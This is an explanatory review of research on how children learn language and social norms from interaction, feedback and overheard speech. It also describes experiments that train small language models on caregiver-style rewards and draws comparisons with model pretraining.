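The older toddlers learned from a person in the room even when she ignored them, and they did significantly better with a speaker in the room than with one on a screen. Responsiveness made no significant difference. The two unresponsive speakers, one in the room and one on a screen, followed the same script, so their words, gaze and timing were much the same. The older children used the woman's gaze when she sat opposite them, but not reliably when she was on a screen. Attention does not explain the pattern either, since average looking time was above 80% in every condition and children who watched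 more of the lesson were not significantly more likely to choose the right object.

These results do not cleanly separate the groups that learned from those that did not. Among the 24-month-olds, only the group with a responsive speaker in the room scored above chance, but the four groups did not differ significantly from one another. Older children with a responsive speaker on screen averaged 2.55, but individual scores varied so much that the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.9, which would mean no learning, to about 3.2, which would match the children taught in person. The study did not find that on-screen responsiveness helped with this task, but with a sample of this size it could have missed a real benefit.

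### From the screen to the table

The most obvious difference between the two studies is the test. In *Skype Me!* the children answered by looking at a screen, so those taught by video chat never had to apply the verb to anything off screen. The children taught in person had to switch from real life to a screen, which may have been difficult. In the later study, the children taught by video had to recognise real objects, while the others had already seen those objects in person.

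Experiments with a live teacher in every condition show that switching between a touchscreen and a real object is difficult in itself. In *Transfer of Problem Solving Skills from Touchscreen to 3D Model*, an adult showed 15-month-olds how to press either a real button or a picture of one on a touchscreen. The babies copied the action more often when they were then given the same kind of button than when they had to switch, in either direction. *The Role of Interactional Quality in Learning from Touch Screens during Infancy* adds that babies who had to switch did no better with spoken hints, but still did better than babies who had seen no demonstration. One explanation, described in *Do semantic contextual cues facilitate transfer learning from video in toddlers?*, is that changes in colour, brightness, motion and depth make it harder for a child to match what it sees now with what it remembers.

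Yet Troseth, Saylor and Archer concluded in 2006 that responsiveness can help children apply what they see on a screen to the real world. In their experiments, which Lovato and Waxman summarise, two-year-olds found a hidden toy 77% of the time after watching someone hide it in the room, but only 27% of the time after watching on video. In a second experiment, a woman on a live video link played with each child for five minutes before hiding the toy. These children found it 65% of the time, compared with 35% for children who had watched a recording of her playing with someone else. Searching a real room after watching a screen is as clear a case of transfer as choosing the modi.

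Those five minutes may have taught the children that a person on a screen could talk about the children's own lives and surroundings. The woman talked with the parent about a recent birthday or the family pet, and directed the child to a sticker under the child's chair. People on television don't interact with viewers this way, and nearly all the children in the 2018 study watched television every week. The children took part before video chat over the internet was common, so they had good reason to assume that people on screens talk about somewhere else. Troseth and colleagues think that using a child's name and waiting for attention were not enough to change that assumption.

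The teaching also differed in ways unrelated to responsiveness. Children in *Skype Me!* heard each verb twelve times and could see the action as they heard its name, whereas the modi was out of sight and the children heard its name only four times. Looking towards the correct half of a screen may also require a less secure memory than choosing an object by hand. Any of these differences could have made the verbs easier to learn, and the two studies differed in all of them at once.

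### An adult beside the child

If children doubt that the screen has anything to do with them, someone in the room could help by showing that it does. Troseth and colleagues report that in one experiment with the modi task, more children learned the word from video when their parents pointed out that the objects on television were the same as those in the room. The parents did not need to teach the word themselves.

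In another experiment with this task, toddlers were more willing to follow requests, such as touching a shoulder, from a speaker on video chat than from a recorded one, but they did not learn more words from her. They were more likely to learn the words when an adult beside them had first shown them how to respond to her. An adult's example may also have helped in the hidden-toy study, where the children watched their parents chat with the woman on the screen.

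Using media with an adult improves young children's learning slightly, across many kinds of media. *Does adult-child co-use during digital media use improve children's learning* (Taylor, Sala and colleagues, 2024) combined 17 studies with 1,288 children up to six years old. Children who used media with an adult scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.34). If scores follow a bell curve, a child with an adult would outscore a child from the comparison group about 56% of the time. The analysis could not establish which kind of help worked best, and "with an adult" covers everything from sitting quietly together to discussing the programme. Taylor and colleagues also cite a 2023 meta-analysis in which television, apps and e-books all improved young children's vocabulary but video chat had no significant effect, so the success of video chat in *Skype Me!* may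 not generalise.

### Counterparts in a language model

Of the four explanations, attention is the easiest to rule out for a language model, since pretraining doesn't skip dull passages. The drawback is that a model learns from spam and abuse as well as from good conversation, unless its developers filter out the bad text first.

Text contains no gaze or pointing to show what a speaker is referring to, but written description partly makes up for this. "Don't do that!" teaches little about conduct to a learner who can't tell what the other person did. People who write for absent readers have to describe what a speaker could point at, so a novel or a letter of complaint usually explains what the offender did, though a bare transcript of a family dinner may not.

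The timing of a partner's responses has no close counterpart in language model training, even in RLHF. A baby has to work out which of its own acts brought a smile, and a delay presumably makes this harder. In RLHF, the training program records the score for each answer, so the score has the same effect whether it arrives in a second or a week.

The difficulty of transfer has the closest counterpart in language models. A toddler can hear a woman on a screen name an object, the modi, and still fail to choose it on the table. A base model learns about honesty mostly from texts in which other people practise it, praise it or fail at it, and its developers then want an assistant that is honest in its own replies. The tasks are similar, but the obstacles may differ. A toddler may struggle because a picture lacks depth, or because it has learned from years of television that people on screens are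 talking about somewhere else. Neither reason applies to a model, so only experiments on models can establish how well norms learned from text carry over to a model's own conduct.

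## Learning from replies to one's own speech

In the video-chat experiments, the teacher adapted to the child's attention, but she taught the same word whatever the child said. In everyday talk, a parent may answer, query, repeat or ignore what a small child says. Because these replies depend on the child's own speech, they could teach the child how well its own attempts are working, which it can't learn by listening to other people.

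### Babbling and birdsong

At about six months, babies begin to produce syllables such as "ba" and "da", moving from consonant to vowel about as quickly as adults do. In the experiment mentioned earlier, nine-month-olds picked up the sound patterns of their mothers' replies only when the replies followed the infants' own babbling (Goldstein and Schwade, 2008, *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning*).

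The content of the mothers' replies mattered as well as the timing. According to *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, babies who heard clear, resonant vowels in reply produced more of them, while those who heard words that alternated consonants and vowels produced more consonant-vowel syllables. The babies adopted the form of their mothers' speech but not the exact sounds. A baby whose mother answered "doggy" might say "baba" more often without attempting a "d" or a "g". Goldstein and Schwade concluded that the babies had found a pattern in the replies and applied it to sounds of their own. Exposure to the right sounds was not enough to produce a rapid change, but the experiment does not show whether the control babies would have caught up after weeks of listening.

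A mother's reply gives the baby an example to follow as well as a reaction. Researchers can separate the two in cowbirds, because female cowbirds don't sing, yet males that live with them still change their songs to suit the females' preferences. In 1988 Meredith West and Andrew King reported that females respond to particular songs with a quick wing movement, or "wing stroke", and that these songs are also especially effective at getting females to adopt a mating posture. *Revisiting West and King 1988* (Reflections on Papers Past, 2020) explains that researchers had previously thought only sounds shaped the development of song. A wing stroke is more like a numerical score than a mother's reply is, because it gives the male nothing to imitate and can only favour some of the songs he already sings.

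The bird research led directly to research on babies. Goldstein, King and West tested 30 mothers with eight-month-olds at Indiana University, with half as a control group, the news outlet KSL reported. They published the results in 2003 as *Social interaction shapes babbling*.

A response can also help just by encouraging practice. Pups of the greater sac-winged bat babble too, and they practise more when their mothers are more responsive. But *Maternal behavior influences vocal practice and learning processes* found no direct correlation between the mothers' feedback and how many kinds of syllable the pups mastered. The effect in human babies was more specific, since different replies led to different sounds.

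### Errors that parents rarely correct

A child can learn to say "he ran" by hearing it often, but it is less obvious how a child who says "he runned" learns to stop. Never hearing "runned" from anyone else is only weak evidence that it is wrong, because children also produce many correct sentences that they have never heard. Linguists call information that a form is wrong *negative evidence* and have long debated how much of it children receive.

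Explicit correction would be the clearest negative evidence, meaning evidence that a form is wrong, but parents rarely correct grammatical errors this way. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, credit this finding to Brown and Hanlon (1970). A learner that makes predictions can get some indirect negative evidence from exposure alone. If it expects "runned" but keeps hearing "ran", it can gradually stop expecting "runned". Language models learn this way in pretraining.

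Parents' ordinary replies may also help. *Child-Robot Interactions for Second Language Tutoring to Preschool Children* describes how adults tend to reformulate a child's error, for example by answering "he runned" with "he ran". Chouinard and Clark argued in 2003 that such reformulations can serve as negative evidence. The child hears the correct form just after trying to express the same meaning, which should make the two forms easy to compare. However, the child may take "he ran" as agreement and miss the correction. The same paper cites a study of conversations between children, in which children learned more when the other child said outright that a form was wrong than when the other child only reformulated it.

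Parents also ask for clarification. *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback* (Fourtassi, 2026) gives an example in which a child says "Need some milk", the caregiver says "Hm?", and the child tries again with "I need some milk". The caregiver may not have been trying to teach grammar. *Communicative Feedback as a Mechanism Supporting the Production of Intelligible Speech* (Nikolaus, Prévot and Fourtassi, 2022) therefore distinguishes communicative feedback, which shows whether the listener has understood, from corrective feedback. *Communicative Feedback in language acquisition* develops this into a theory in which children improve their language by using signs that a conversation has succeeded or failed.

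The theory depends on adults reacting differently to better and worse speech, and they seem to do so very quickly. Elmlinger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Parents' neural dynamics in response to their children's speech*, recorded parents' brain activity as they talked with their two- and three-year-olds. The parents' brains responded rapidly when the children combined several words, compared with when they babbled. This suggests that parents register how advanced a child's speech is as they listen, though telling word combinations from babble is much easier than noticing a missing subject. Bala, Heim and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Modelling in Language Learning*, found that caregivers also change how they reformulate and affirm children's questions and answers as the children grow.

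### Working out what went wrong

If a parent says "what?", the child doesn't know what to change. The sentence may have lacked a subject, the child may have mispronounced a word or chosen the wrong one, or the parent may not have heard over a running tap. This is a problem of *credit assignment*, which means tracing a good or bad result back to the choices that caused it. It is hard here because the reply concerns the whole sentence and depends on more than grammar.

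A learner could solve part of this problem by tracking many replies. Suppose a parent asks "what?" after 20 of every 100 sentences without a subject and after 10 of every 100 complete ones. A single "what?" would tell the learner little, because complete sentences sometimes draw the question too. After several hundred sentences, the difference would be much clearer. But a child who drops subjects mainly when tired and mumbling might still misjudge whether the missing subject or the mumbling prompted the question.

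A reformulation makes the problem easier because the child can compare "he runned" with "he ran" and find the word that changed. "Hm?" gives the child nothing to compare, but it does prompt another try, and in the milk example the child found the missing word without help.

It is difficult to test in real families which replies improve children's grammar, because each child hears every kind and making parents withhold one for years would be unethical. Liu and colleagues therefore used small language models in place of children.

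### Caregivers' reactions as rewards

Liu and colleagues first pretrained small models through passive exposure, using only the adults' speech from CHILDES, a large archive of transcribed conversations between children and adults. Different models received 100,000, 1 million or 10 million words. Their performance measured how much a learner could gain from passive exposure alone, and served as the baseline for the rest of the study.

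The researchers then used software to label how adults in the archive had responded to real children. The labels covered four kinds of feedback:

- **Communicative feedback** included requests for clarification, such as "huh?", and acknowledgments, such as "okay". A request for clarification counted against the child's sentence and an acknowledgment counted in its favour.
- **Structural alignment** measured how far the adult reused the child's sentence frame, even with different words.
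- **Semantic contingency** measured how close the reply was in meaning to what the child had said, as a sign that the adult had stayed on topic.
- **Affective feedback** measured approval and warmth in the adult's reply.

The software measured reuse of the sentence frame by comparing pairs of neighbouring parts of speech. "I eat apples" has two such pairs, pronoun-verb and verb-noun. If an adult answers "You eat bananas too", the reply contains both pairs and adds a third. The score is the number of shared pairs divided by the number in the sentence that has more, here two out of three.

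For each kind of feedback, the researchers trained a reward model to predict an adult's reaction to a child's sentence. The reward model for clarification requests, for example, learned which sorts of sentence tend to make adults say "what?", without needing any grammatical rules.

In the last stage, each pretrained model was given the first word or two of a sentence and completed it. The reward model scored the sentence, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring kinds of sentence more likely. The training was on-policy, meaning that the models learned from sentences they had produced themselves. To prevent them from getting high scores with nonsense, the researchers penalised them for drifting too far from their pretrained behaviour. They also gave a fixed low score to sentences that were too short or ran on without ending.

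The algorithm has the same credit assignment problem as a child who hears "what?", because it gets one number for a whole sentence. Training on a very large number of scored sentences helps address this. A good word may lose some probability when it appears in a bad sentence, but can regain it when it appears in good ones.

#### Which reactions helped

To judge the results, Liu and colleagues had each trained model produce up to 10,000 sentences at a time, and a separate program estimated whether each sentence was grammatical. *Automatic Annotation of Grammaticality in Child-Caregiver Conversations* (2024) describes this program, which its developers trained on hand-labelled conversations. The table shows how much each reward changed the estimated probability that a sentence was grammatical, in percentage points, compared with pretraining alone.

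| Reaction that the reward model predicted | Change after 1 million words of pretraining | Change after 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing the child's sentence frame | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Asking for clarification (counted as bad) | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Acknowledging | +1.7 (not significant) | +1.7 (not significant) |
| Staying on topic | −9.2 | −6.1 |
| Warmth | −3.8 | −3.1 |

Reuse of the sentence frame helped most. Liu and colleagues suggest that competent speakers are more likely to repeat parts of a well-formed sentence, so reuse marks good grammar even when the adult doesn't intend to teach. Clarification requests also helped, consistent with an earlier experiment that used the same method, Nikolaus and Fourtassi's *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*.

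Practice alone does not explain these gains, because all the models practised in the same way, yet their grammar improved under some rewards and got worse under others. This comparison partly substitutes for a yoked control, in which a model would receive scores unconnected to its own sentences.

Rewarding the model for staying on topic may have harmed its grammar because adults reformulate children's errors. If a child says "he runned" and an adult answers "he ran", the two sentences are very close in meaning, so the reward model could learn to give errors high scores. The model trained on this reward produced phrases such as "he a lion" and "a big flower red". It also used a wider range of words than models trained on the other kinds of feedback, so this reward may help vocabulary while damaging grammar. Rewarding warmth led to longer sentences, which offer more chances to make a mistake,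 but the estimates in the table already account for length.

These negative results don't mean that parents should avoid staying on topic or being warm. A child who hears "he ran" in a reply hears the correct form, but the simulated learner received only a numerical prediction of one feature of the reply. Liu and colleagues therefore tested whether caregivers' reactions contain information about grammar that a learner could use as a reward, not everything a child can gain from an answer.

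The measure of reuse can also miss errors in the form of a word. If a child says "He runned" and an adult replies "He ran", both sentences consist of a pronoun followed by a verb. If the software recognises "runned" as a verb, the reply gets a perfect score for reuse and the error receives a high reward. The measure should be better at detecting missing words. If an adult answers "Need some milk" with "You need some milk?", the reply contains a pronoun followed by a verb, a pair that the child's sentence lacks, and this lowers the score. This may be useful in practice, because Fourtassi reports that at least 40% of children's grammatical errors involve leaving out a required element.

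### Better sentences but no better at the tests

Liu and colleagues also tested the models on minimal pairs. Each pair contains a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one, such as "The dogs in the park are jumping" and "The dog in the park are jumping". A model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. The pairs came from two large collections, BLiMP and Zorro. Zorro uses vocabulary from child-directed speech.

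None of the four kinds of feedback reliably improved the scores on either collection. Nikolaus and Fourtassi had found the same with clarification requests. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) describes a similar pattern. Rewarding models for communicating successfully changed how they spoke but did not improve their results on linguistic evaluations. The models produced better sentences, but the tests detected no improvement in their knowledge of grammar.

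The models may have come to favour sentences they already handled well, which would reduce their errors without a new grasp of the rules. The model rewarded for reuse produced sentences such as "he is a turtle", "i am a monkey" and "you are a good boy". It also produced "we are a good boy", so a familiar frame did not guarantee that the words in it agreed. These few samples illustrate the possibility but can't settle whether it happened.

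Another possibility is that the models learned something the tests don't measure. BLiMP and Zorro mostly cover classic grammar problems, such as subject-verb agreement, rather than the omissions common in children's speech. Reinforcement learning acts directly only on sentences the model produces. If the model seldom produces a construction, the reward has little chance to improve its handling of it, but a minimal-pair test may still include it.

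The researchers did raise the test scores with an idealised reward, which rated sentences by whether they were grammatical. This shows that reinforcement learning can in principle affect performance on the tests. But the reward model had learned to recognise good grammar from the same collections of sentence pairs used in the tests, so its success is only weak evidence of what parents' reactions could achieve.

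On the available evidence, realistic feedback changed which sentences the models tended to say, but it is uncertain whether they also learned any general rules. This resembles the difference between complying with a norm and knowing it. In the sticker experiment, young children knew how much they should share but gave away less. Conversely, a learner's behaviour may improve without any measurable gain in its ability to tell right from wrong.

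### Interaction compared with more text

Researchers can also judge the value of feedback by how much extra text would produce the same improvement. Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for storytelling in *Once Upon a Time*. They pretrained a small model, the student, and repeatedly had it continue an opening that began "Let me tell you a long, magical tale". A larger model, the teacher, graded each story from 0 to 3 for readability, coherence and creativity. The student's reward combined these grades with a bonus for longer stories.

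A student pretrained on 90 million words told 331,200 stories in this way. Afterwards, the teacher graded its stories higher than those of a student pretrained on 500 million words without storytelling practice. Mayer Martins and colleagues conclude that 1 million words of interactive learning improved storytelling as much as 410 million additional words of pretraining.

The comparison is less lopsided than it sounds. The 1 million "words" of interaction appear to be the grades, since three grades for each of 331,200 stories make 993,600. That count leaves out the stories the student wrote, each of which could run to 100 tokens. The same teacher graded stories during training and judged the final ones, so the student may partly have learned what that teacher scores highly. The practice also concentrated on one task, while the extra 410 million words were general text.

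Tests of other abilities offer a more independent check. After practice, a student pretrained on 900 million words improved from 30.3% to 33.1% accuracy at tracking what happened to objects in a described scene, although the reward did not directly target this skill. Keeping track of things is useful in a coherent story, so the skill may have carried over. The student's average on a set of general language tasks fell by 0.7 percentage points, and most of its other results barely changed.

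#### The BabyLM competition

The storytelling model was an entry in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train good language models on no more than 100 million words. Mayer Martins and colleagues estimate that a child hears between 100 million and 1 billion words by the age of 13, so the limit is at the low end of that range. In 2025 the organisers added an interaction track. Entrants could use a larger model to grade or correct the learner's output, but the words the larger model supplied counted towards the 100 million.

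*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that models generally did better in the main track, where they learned from text alone, than in the interaction track, where they could receive individual feedback. The storytelling model won the interaction track with an average score of 37.6, but the best text-only baseline scored 43.5. The paper concludes that interaction is not yet as effective as ordinary pretraining on natural text.

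However, the 43.5 came from a model that had a different architecture and learned to predict missing words in a different way. Comparing models that share the basic GPT-2 Small architecture gives a better idea of what interaction adds.

| Model and training | Language tasks | Similarity to human learners | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, text only | 55.4 | 17.1 | 36.2 |
| GPT-2 Small, corrections from a teacher | 54.1 | 20.4 | 37.3 |
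| GPT-2 Small, grades for stories | 54.4 | 20.8 | 37.6 |
| Best text-only baseline, a different architecture | 62.7 | 24.2 | 43.5 |

Among the GPT-2 Small models, the two interactive ones have slightly higher averages than the text-only one, entirely because of their scores in the second column. That column includes measures such as whether the words a model assigns low probability are the ones that slow human readers down. Both interactive models did slightly worse than the text-only model on the language tasks. Differences of a point or so between single models could also be due to chance.

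The model that received corrections most resembles a child whose parents reformulate the child's errors. The student completed a passage, and the teacher rewrote the completion to improve its grammar, coherence and relevance. The student then learned to predict the rewritten version, and later to prefer it to its own. Unlike a grade, the rewrite showed what a better completion would look like, but it brought no clear advantage over grades in the competition.

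In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) used corrections to improve small models' conversation. The models tended to repeat themselves and often gave replies unrelated to the question. When asked what it liked to do in summer, one model repeated the question and then switched to the weather. A larger model edited such replies, and training on the edited versions made the small models' replies more grammatical and better connected. The small models still had difficulty giving prompt and relevant answers over several turns.

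#### How much exposure a learner needs first

Feedback barely helped models with very little pretraining. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, results were consistent only for models pretrained on at least 1 million words. Models pretrained on 100,000 words produced many non-words, and their results varied widely between training runs. The storytelling student pretrained on only 20 million words learned to tell longer stories, but its grades stayed close to zero. Salhan and colleagues likewise found that models trained on fewer than 100 million words struggled to keep up a conversation with a teacher.

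The three thresholds differ because the tasks do, but all three probably exist because a score can only select among things the learner already produces at least occasionally. If every story is gibberish, the grades hardly differ and the algorithm cannot use them to improve. Similarly, a male cowbird that never sang a song the female liked would not benefit from her wing movements. Children may depend less on prior exposure, because an adult's answer can supply a form that the child has never produced.

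### Improvement from trying again

A learner who gets feedback also gets another attempt, and the second attempt may succeed for reasons unrelated to the feedback. The child who said "I need some milk" after "Hm?" may have already known the full sentence and spoken more carefully the second time.

Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, measured this effect in larger language models. Student models attempted visual puzzles and problems in mathematics, programming and linguistics, with up to ten tries at each. In one condition, a teacher model commented on every failed attempt. In another, the student could see its earlier attempts but received no comments.

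Even without comments, the student models solved more problems by the tenth try, with gains ranging from 7.6 percentage points in linguistics to 20.7 in mathematics. With the most helpful teacher for each student, the gains ranged from 17.6 to 36.9 points, so retrying alone achieved between 43% and 56% of the improvement seen with the best teachers. When models commented on their own work, they did only slightly or moderately better than when they retried without comments.

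Good feedback from the teachers still added 10 to 17 points. But the gains varied much more between students than between teachers, and models that solved problems well on the first try were not necessarily good at using advice. Cupiał and colleagues recommend comparing any system that learns from feedback with one that gets the same number of attempts without it. The benefit also could not last as long as in the other experiments, because the comments did not change the student models' weights. A student that started the same problem in a new conversation would not have them.

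## What children learn by overhearing and watching

Anthropologists have long described communities where adults rarely talk to babies and the babies begin to speak at about the usual age. This suggests that children don't need replies to their own speech to learn a language, since those who seldom get any would otherwise fall behind. Researchers have now measured this pattern among speakers of Tseltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico. Tseltal mothers carry their babies on their backs for most of the day, so the babies are present for nearly everything their mothers do and say.

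### How much Tseltal children hear

Casillas, Brown and Levinson (2020), in *Early Language Experience in a Tseltal Mayan Village*, studied ten children aged two months to three years. They left each family with an audio recorder and a wearable camera that took a photo every 30 seconds, and recorded for 9 to 11 hours. The photos helped them work out whom each speaker was addressing. Transcribing one minute of audio took about 50 minutes, so they transcribed only an hour per child, including 45 minutes chosen at random.

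In the random clips, people spoke to the child for an average of 3.63 minutes an hour, roughly a third of the figure for North American children. Speech to other people filled another 21.05 minutes an hour. The speech addressed to babies was also mostly unlike American mothers' replies. Foushee and Srinivasan (2024), in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, report that Tseltal caregivers mainly use brief commands such as "don't cry" and are unlikely to name what a baby is looking at or answer its babbling.

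The children nevertheless reached the usual milestones on time, as far as the recordings can show. Around the first birthday, 58% of their sounds were speech-like, compared with about 60% in an American sample, and all five children aged 14 months or more combined words. These coarse measures show roughly when words appear but not how many words a child knows, and the link between speech addressed to children and their progress is clearest for vocabulary. The ten children's ages also spanned three years, so the results at any given age depend on one or two children.

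The recordings don't show that the children learned mainly from overheard speech. Casillas and colleagues doubt that they did, because children heard less of it as they grew older, several people talking at once are hard to follow, and a child within earshot may not be listening. They think short bursts of conversation during daily routines may matter more, since a routine makes it easier to guess what people will say and do. In the liveliest stretches of the recordings, people spoke to the child for 13.28 minutes an hour, nearly four times the average rate. In a Yucatec Mayan village, where adults also speak to children infrequently, the variety of words people used with two-year-olds predicted the children's vocabulary eleven months later. Foushee and Srinivasan acknowledge that no study has found a similar link for the amount of speech children overhear.

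Even 3.63 minutes of direct speech an hour adds up to more than 200 hours over a year of ten-hour days, and five hours of live Mandarin were enough to change how American babies heard its consonants. The Tseltal recordings therefore show that children can learn language with much less direct speech than American children get, but they don't show that children could learn it with none. Casillas warned in the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Tseltal children learn language with minimal child-directed speech* (2020) that the results "do not mean that child-directed speech doesn't matter".

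### Words that nobody says to a baby

To isolate learning from overheard speech, Foushee and Srinivasan needed words that adults never say to babies. Tseltal adults greet one another with honorifics that depend on the speakers' sex and relative age, and sometimes on kinship or authority. There is no honorific for greeting an infant, so a baby who knows these terms must have learned them from other people's greetings.

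The researchers first tested ordinary nouns with 21 infants aged 5 to 15 months, none of whom could walk yet. Each infant sat on its mother's lap in front of two screens showing, for example, a baby and some corn. The mother kept her eyes closed, heard a sentence through headphones and repeated it aloud. The researchers measured where the infant looked for about the next three seconds. An infant who spends 55% of its looking time on the corn when its mother names the corn, and 45% when she names the baby, scores 0.10, the difference between the two. An infant who doesn't know the words should average zero.

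The Tseltal infants averaged 0.11, and 17 of the 21 scored above zero. Those aged 10 to 13 months averaged 0.13, compared with 0.055 for American infants of the same age in an earlier study. The samples are too small, and the babies' lives too different, to conclude that the Tseltal infants were ahead. But they showed no sign of the large delay that many psychologists would expect in infants who are rarely spoken to directly. They could still have learned nouns from the little speech that people addressed to them.

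An experiment with honorifics removes that possibility. Twenty-one infants, 17 of whom had taken part in the first experiment, saw an old woman beside a young man, or an old man beside a young woman, while their mothers said one of the four main greeting terms. The average score was 0.14, about as large as the effect for nouns, and 11 of the 15 infants with enough data scored above zero. The effect was not statistically significant in a test comparing the infants' individual averages with zero.

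A second analysis, which could include more trials, compared each baby's looking before and after the word and found a clear shift towards the right face. But it counted looking time in 20-millisecond slices, and a baby's gaze rarely changes from one slice to the next, so the analysis probably overstates how certain the result is. The two faces also differed in both sex and age, so a baby could do well by associating a term only with women or only with old people. The experiment is good but not conclusive evidence that infants learn words from other people's conversations.

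The evidence is firmer for older children. By age two, as Foushee and Srinivasan note, children in laboratory experiments can learn a new word by watching two other people talk. But these experiments usually make the task easy. The speakers repeat and stress a single word, look or point at the object, and the child has little else to pay attention to. At home, children have to stop what they are doing and follow a conversation that nobody has simplified for them.

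Greeting someone correctly is also a matter of manners, so an infant who links a greeting term with the right sort of face has learned part of a social norm. The test can't show whether the infant knows that people *ought* to use the term.

### Why overhearing can work when a recording fails

Overheard talk is passive exposure, but so was the recorded Mandarin, from which American babies learned nothing measurable. One difference is the amount of speech. The recorded Mandarin course lasted five hours in total. A Tseltal infant overhears 21.05 minutes of speech an hour, which adds up to five hours in about 14 waking hours.

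The setting also differs. A baby on its mother's back hears her clearly, can often see what she is attending to, and is in the same place as the people and things she talks about. Tseltal greetings are loud, frequent and have a distinctive melody. The person greeted replies, so a baby who looks round at the sound can see who the greeting was for. The speakers respond to each other, though not to the baby, and their words fit what they are doing, so a child has less reason to ignore them than to ignore people on television.

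How well children learn from overheard speech may also depend on their experience. Foushee and Srinivasan suggest that children whose parents constantly direct their attention may learn to ignore other people's conversations, while children with fewer direct conversations become better at listening in. The babies in the Mandarin study came from American homes, so they may have had less practice learning from speech that wasn't addressed to them. No one has tested this properly. A direct comparison would have some infants overhear live conversation and others hear a recording of it for the same number of hours.

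Overheard talk is the part of a child's experience that most resembles a language model's pretraining text, because people wrote nearly all of that text for readers other than the model.

### Watching and joining in

The psychologist Barbara Rogoff and other researchers have proposed that Mayan children become expert at learning from what goes on around them. Casillas and colleagues describe features of Tseltal life that fit this view. Adults encourage young children to attend to nearby activities, and their exchanges with children tend to be more about appropriate actions and responses than about what words mean. From about three, children may help watch their infant siblings. By five, most do daily chores and look after younger children.

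A child who can do this has learned many norms, apparently with few formal lessons. But joining in combines watching with contingent feedback, since a child who holds a baby badly will soon hear the baby cry or find an adult taking over. To find out what children learn from watching alone, researchers have to control what the child sees and does before the test.

### Protest at a broken rule

Researchers also need a sign that a child has learned a norm. Copying an adult isn't enough, because the child may know what people usually do without knowing that they're supposed to do it. Two-year-olds are too young to interview about rules, so Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, watched whether the children protested when someone else made a mistake.

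In their first study, 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds learned simple games with invented names. In "daxing", an adult moved a block into a gutter in two ways, by pushing it with a wooden bat and by tilting the board. In the experimental condition, the adult called pushing "daxing" and treated tilting as a slip. In the control condition, the adult presented both as equally good. After the child had taken a turn, a puppet called Max arrived and tilted the board. Max announced "I'm gonna dax now!" in the experimental condition and "I'm gonna show you something!" in the control condition. Each child played two games in each condition.

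The researchers distinguished two kinds of protest. Normative protest used the language of rules, as in "No! It does not go like this!" Imperative protest told Max what to do without mentioning a rule, as in "Take the stick!" An imperative might express only the child's own preference, but such a preference should lead to equal protest in both conditions, because Max did the same thing in each.

In a further study, 24 three-year-olds took a harder test. In both conditions, they learned the same game, in which they rolled a two-coloured block like a die and could put a block through a hole in a wall only when blue came up. Max then used the blocks for ordinary building, after saying either that he would dax (play the game) or that he would rather build. To respond correctly, a child had to know the rule and that it applied only to someone who was playing. Another 24 two-year-olds did a simpler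 version without the die.

The table compares protest in the two conditions. The last column is the average difference divided by how much that difference varied between children, calculated from the published test statistics.

| Age and task | Protest counted | Increase when Max made a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years, one action shown as a slip | Normative only | 0.68 |
| 2 years, one action shown as a slip | Normative only | 0.23 (not significant) |
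| 3 years, Max says whether he is playing | Normative only | 0.97 |
| 3 years, Max says whether he is playing | Either kind | 1.51 |
| 2 years, simpler version | Either kind | 0.54 |

Three-year-olds clearly treated the same action as wrong in one context and acceptable in another. Two-year-olds showed a weaker version of the pattern, mostly by telling Max what to do. The silence of the two-year-olds who didn't object is hard to interpret, since children who intervened more often in the warm-up tasks also protested more later. Some of the silent children may have noticed the mistake but been too shy to say so.

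#### What protest can show

*Young children's protest* (Brandl, Esken and colleagues, 2015) examines how much this method can reveal about children's understanding of norms. One difficulty is that Max said he would dax and then started building. A child who objected might have been correcting his description of what he was doing, much as they would correct someone who called a cat a dog, without thinking that he ought to play properly.

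*Developing an understanding of social norms and games* raises a broader objection, that the rules which define a game are not social norms. Someone who tilts the board is not daxing at all, whereas someone who stands too close during a conversation is still having one, but rudely. The paper also argues that real norms are flexible and negotiable, and that children start to learn them in their first year by taking part in social life. On this view, a child could become good at enforcing the rules of invented games and still know little about when a friend will be offended.

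The objection limits how far the game results extend to norms such as sharing or privacy, but it doesn't account for the children's sensitivity to context, which they would need for ordinary norms too. The method also provides evidence that children know a norm, but not that they follow it, because a child gives up very little by protesting. A child who corrects Max may still break the rule when there is something to gain, like the young children who said they should share their stickers and then kept them.

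An adult taught these children the game, sometimes by explaining its rules, and they practised it before Max arrived, so they did not learn by watching alone either.

### Norms from a single act

Later experiments gradually removed the teaching. In earlier experiments, adults gave children up to three hints that a new action followed a rule. They used normative language such as "this is the way it goes", behaved like teachers, and treated the action as a familiar kind of thing to do. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, found that children didn't need the first two hints to infer a rule.

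*Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016), by Marco Schmidt and others, found that three-year-olds inferred a norm just from seeing an adult do something on purpose, even though the adult did nothing, in words or behaviour, to indicate one. The children also objected when someone else broke the supposed rule. The paper calls children of this age "promiscuous normativists", meaning that they readily move from what someone does to what everyone should do.

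This is the clearest case of passive exposure teaching children something they treat as a norm. No one had corrected them, praised them or told them that a rule existed. But these children had already lived among rules for three years, and earlier corrections may have taught them that adults' deliberate actions often follow rules. The experiment shows that three-year-olds can infer this particular norm without feedback, but it leaves open whether children who never received feedback would develop the habit of looking for norms.

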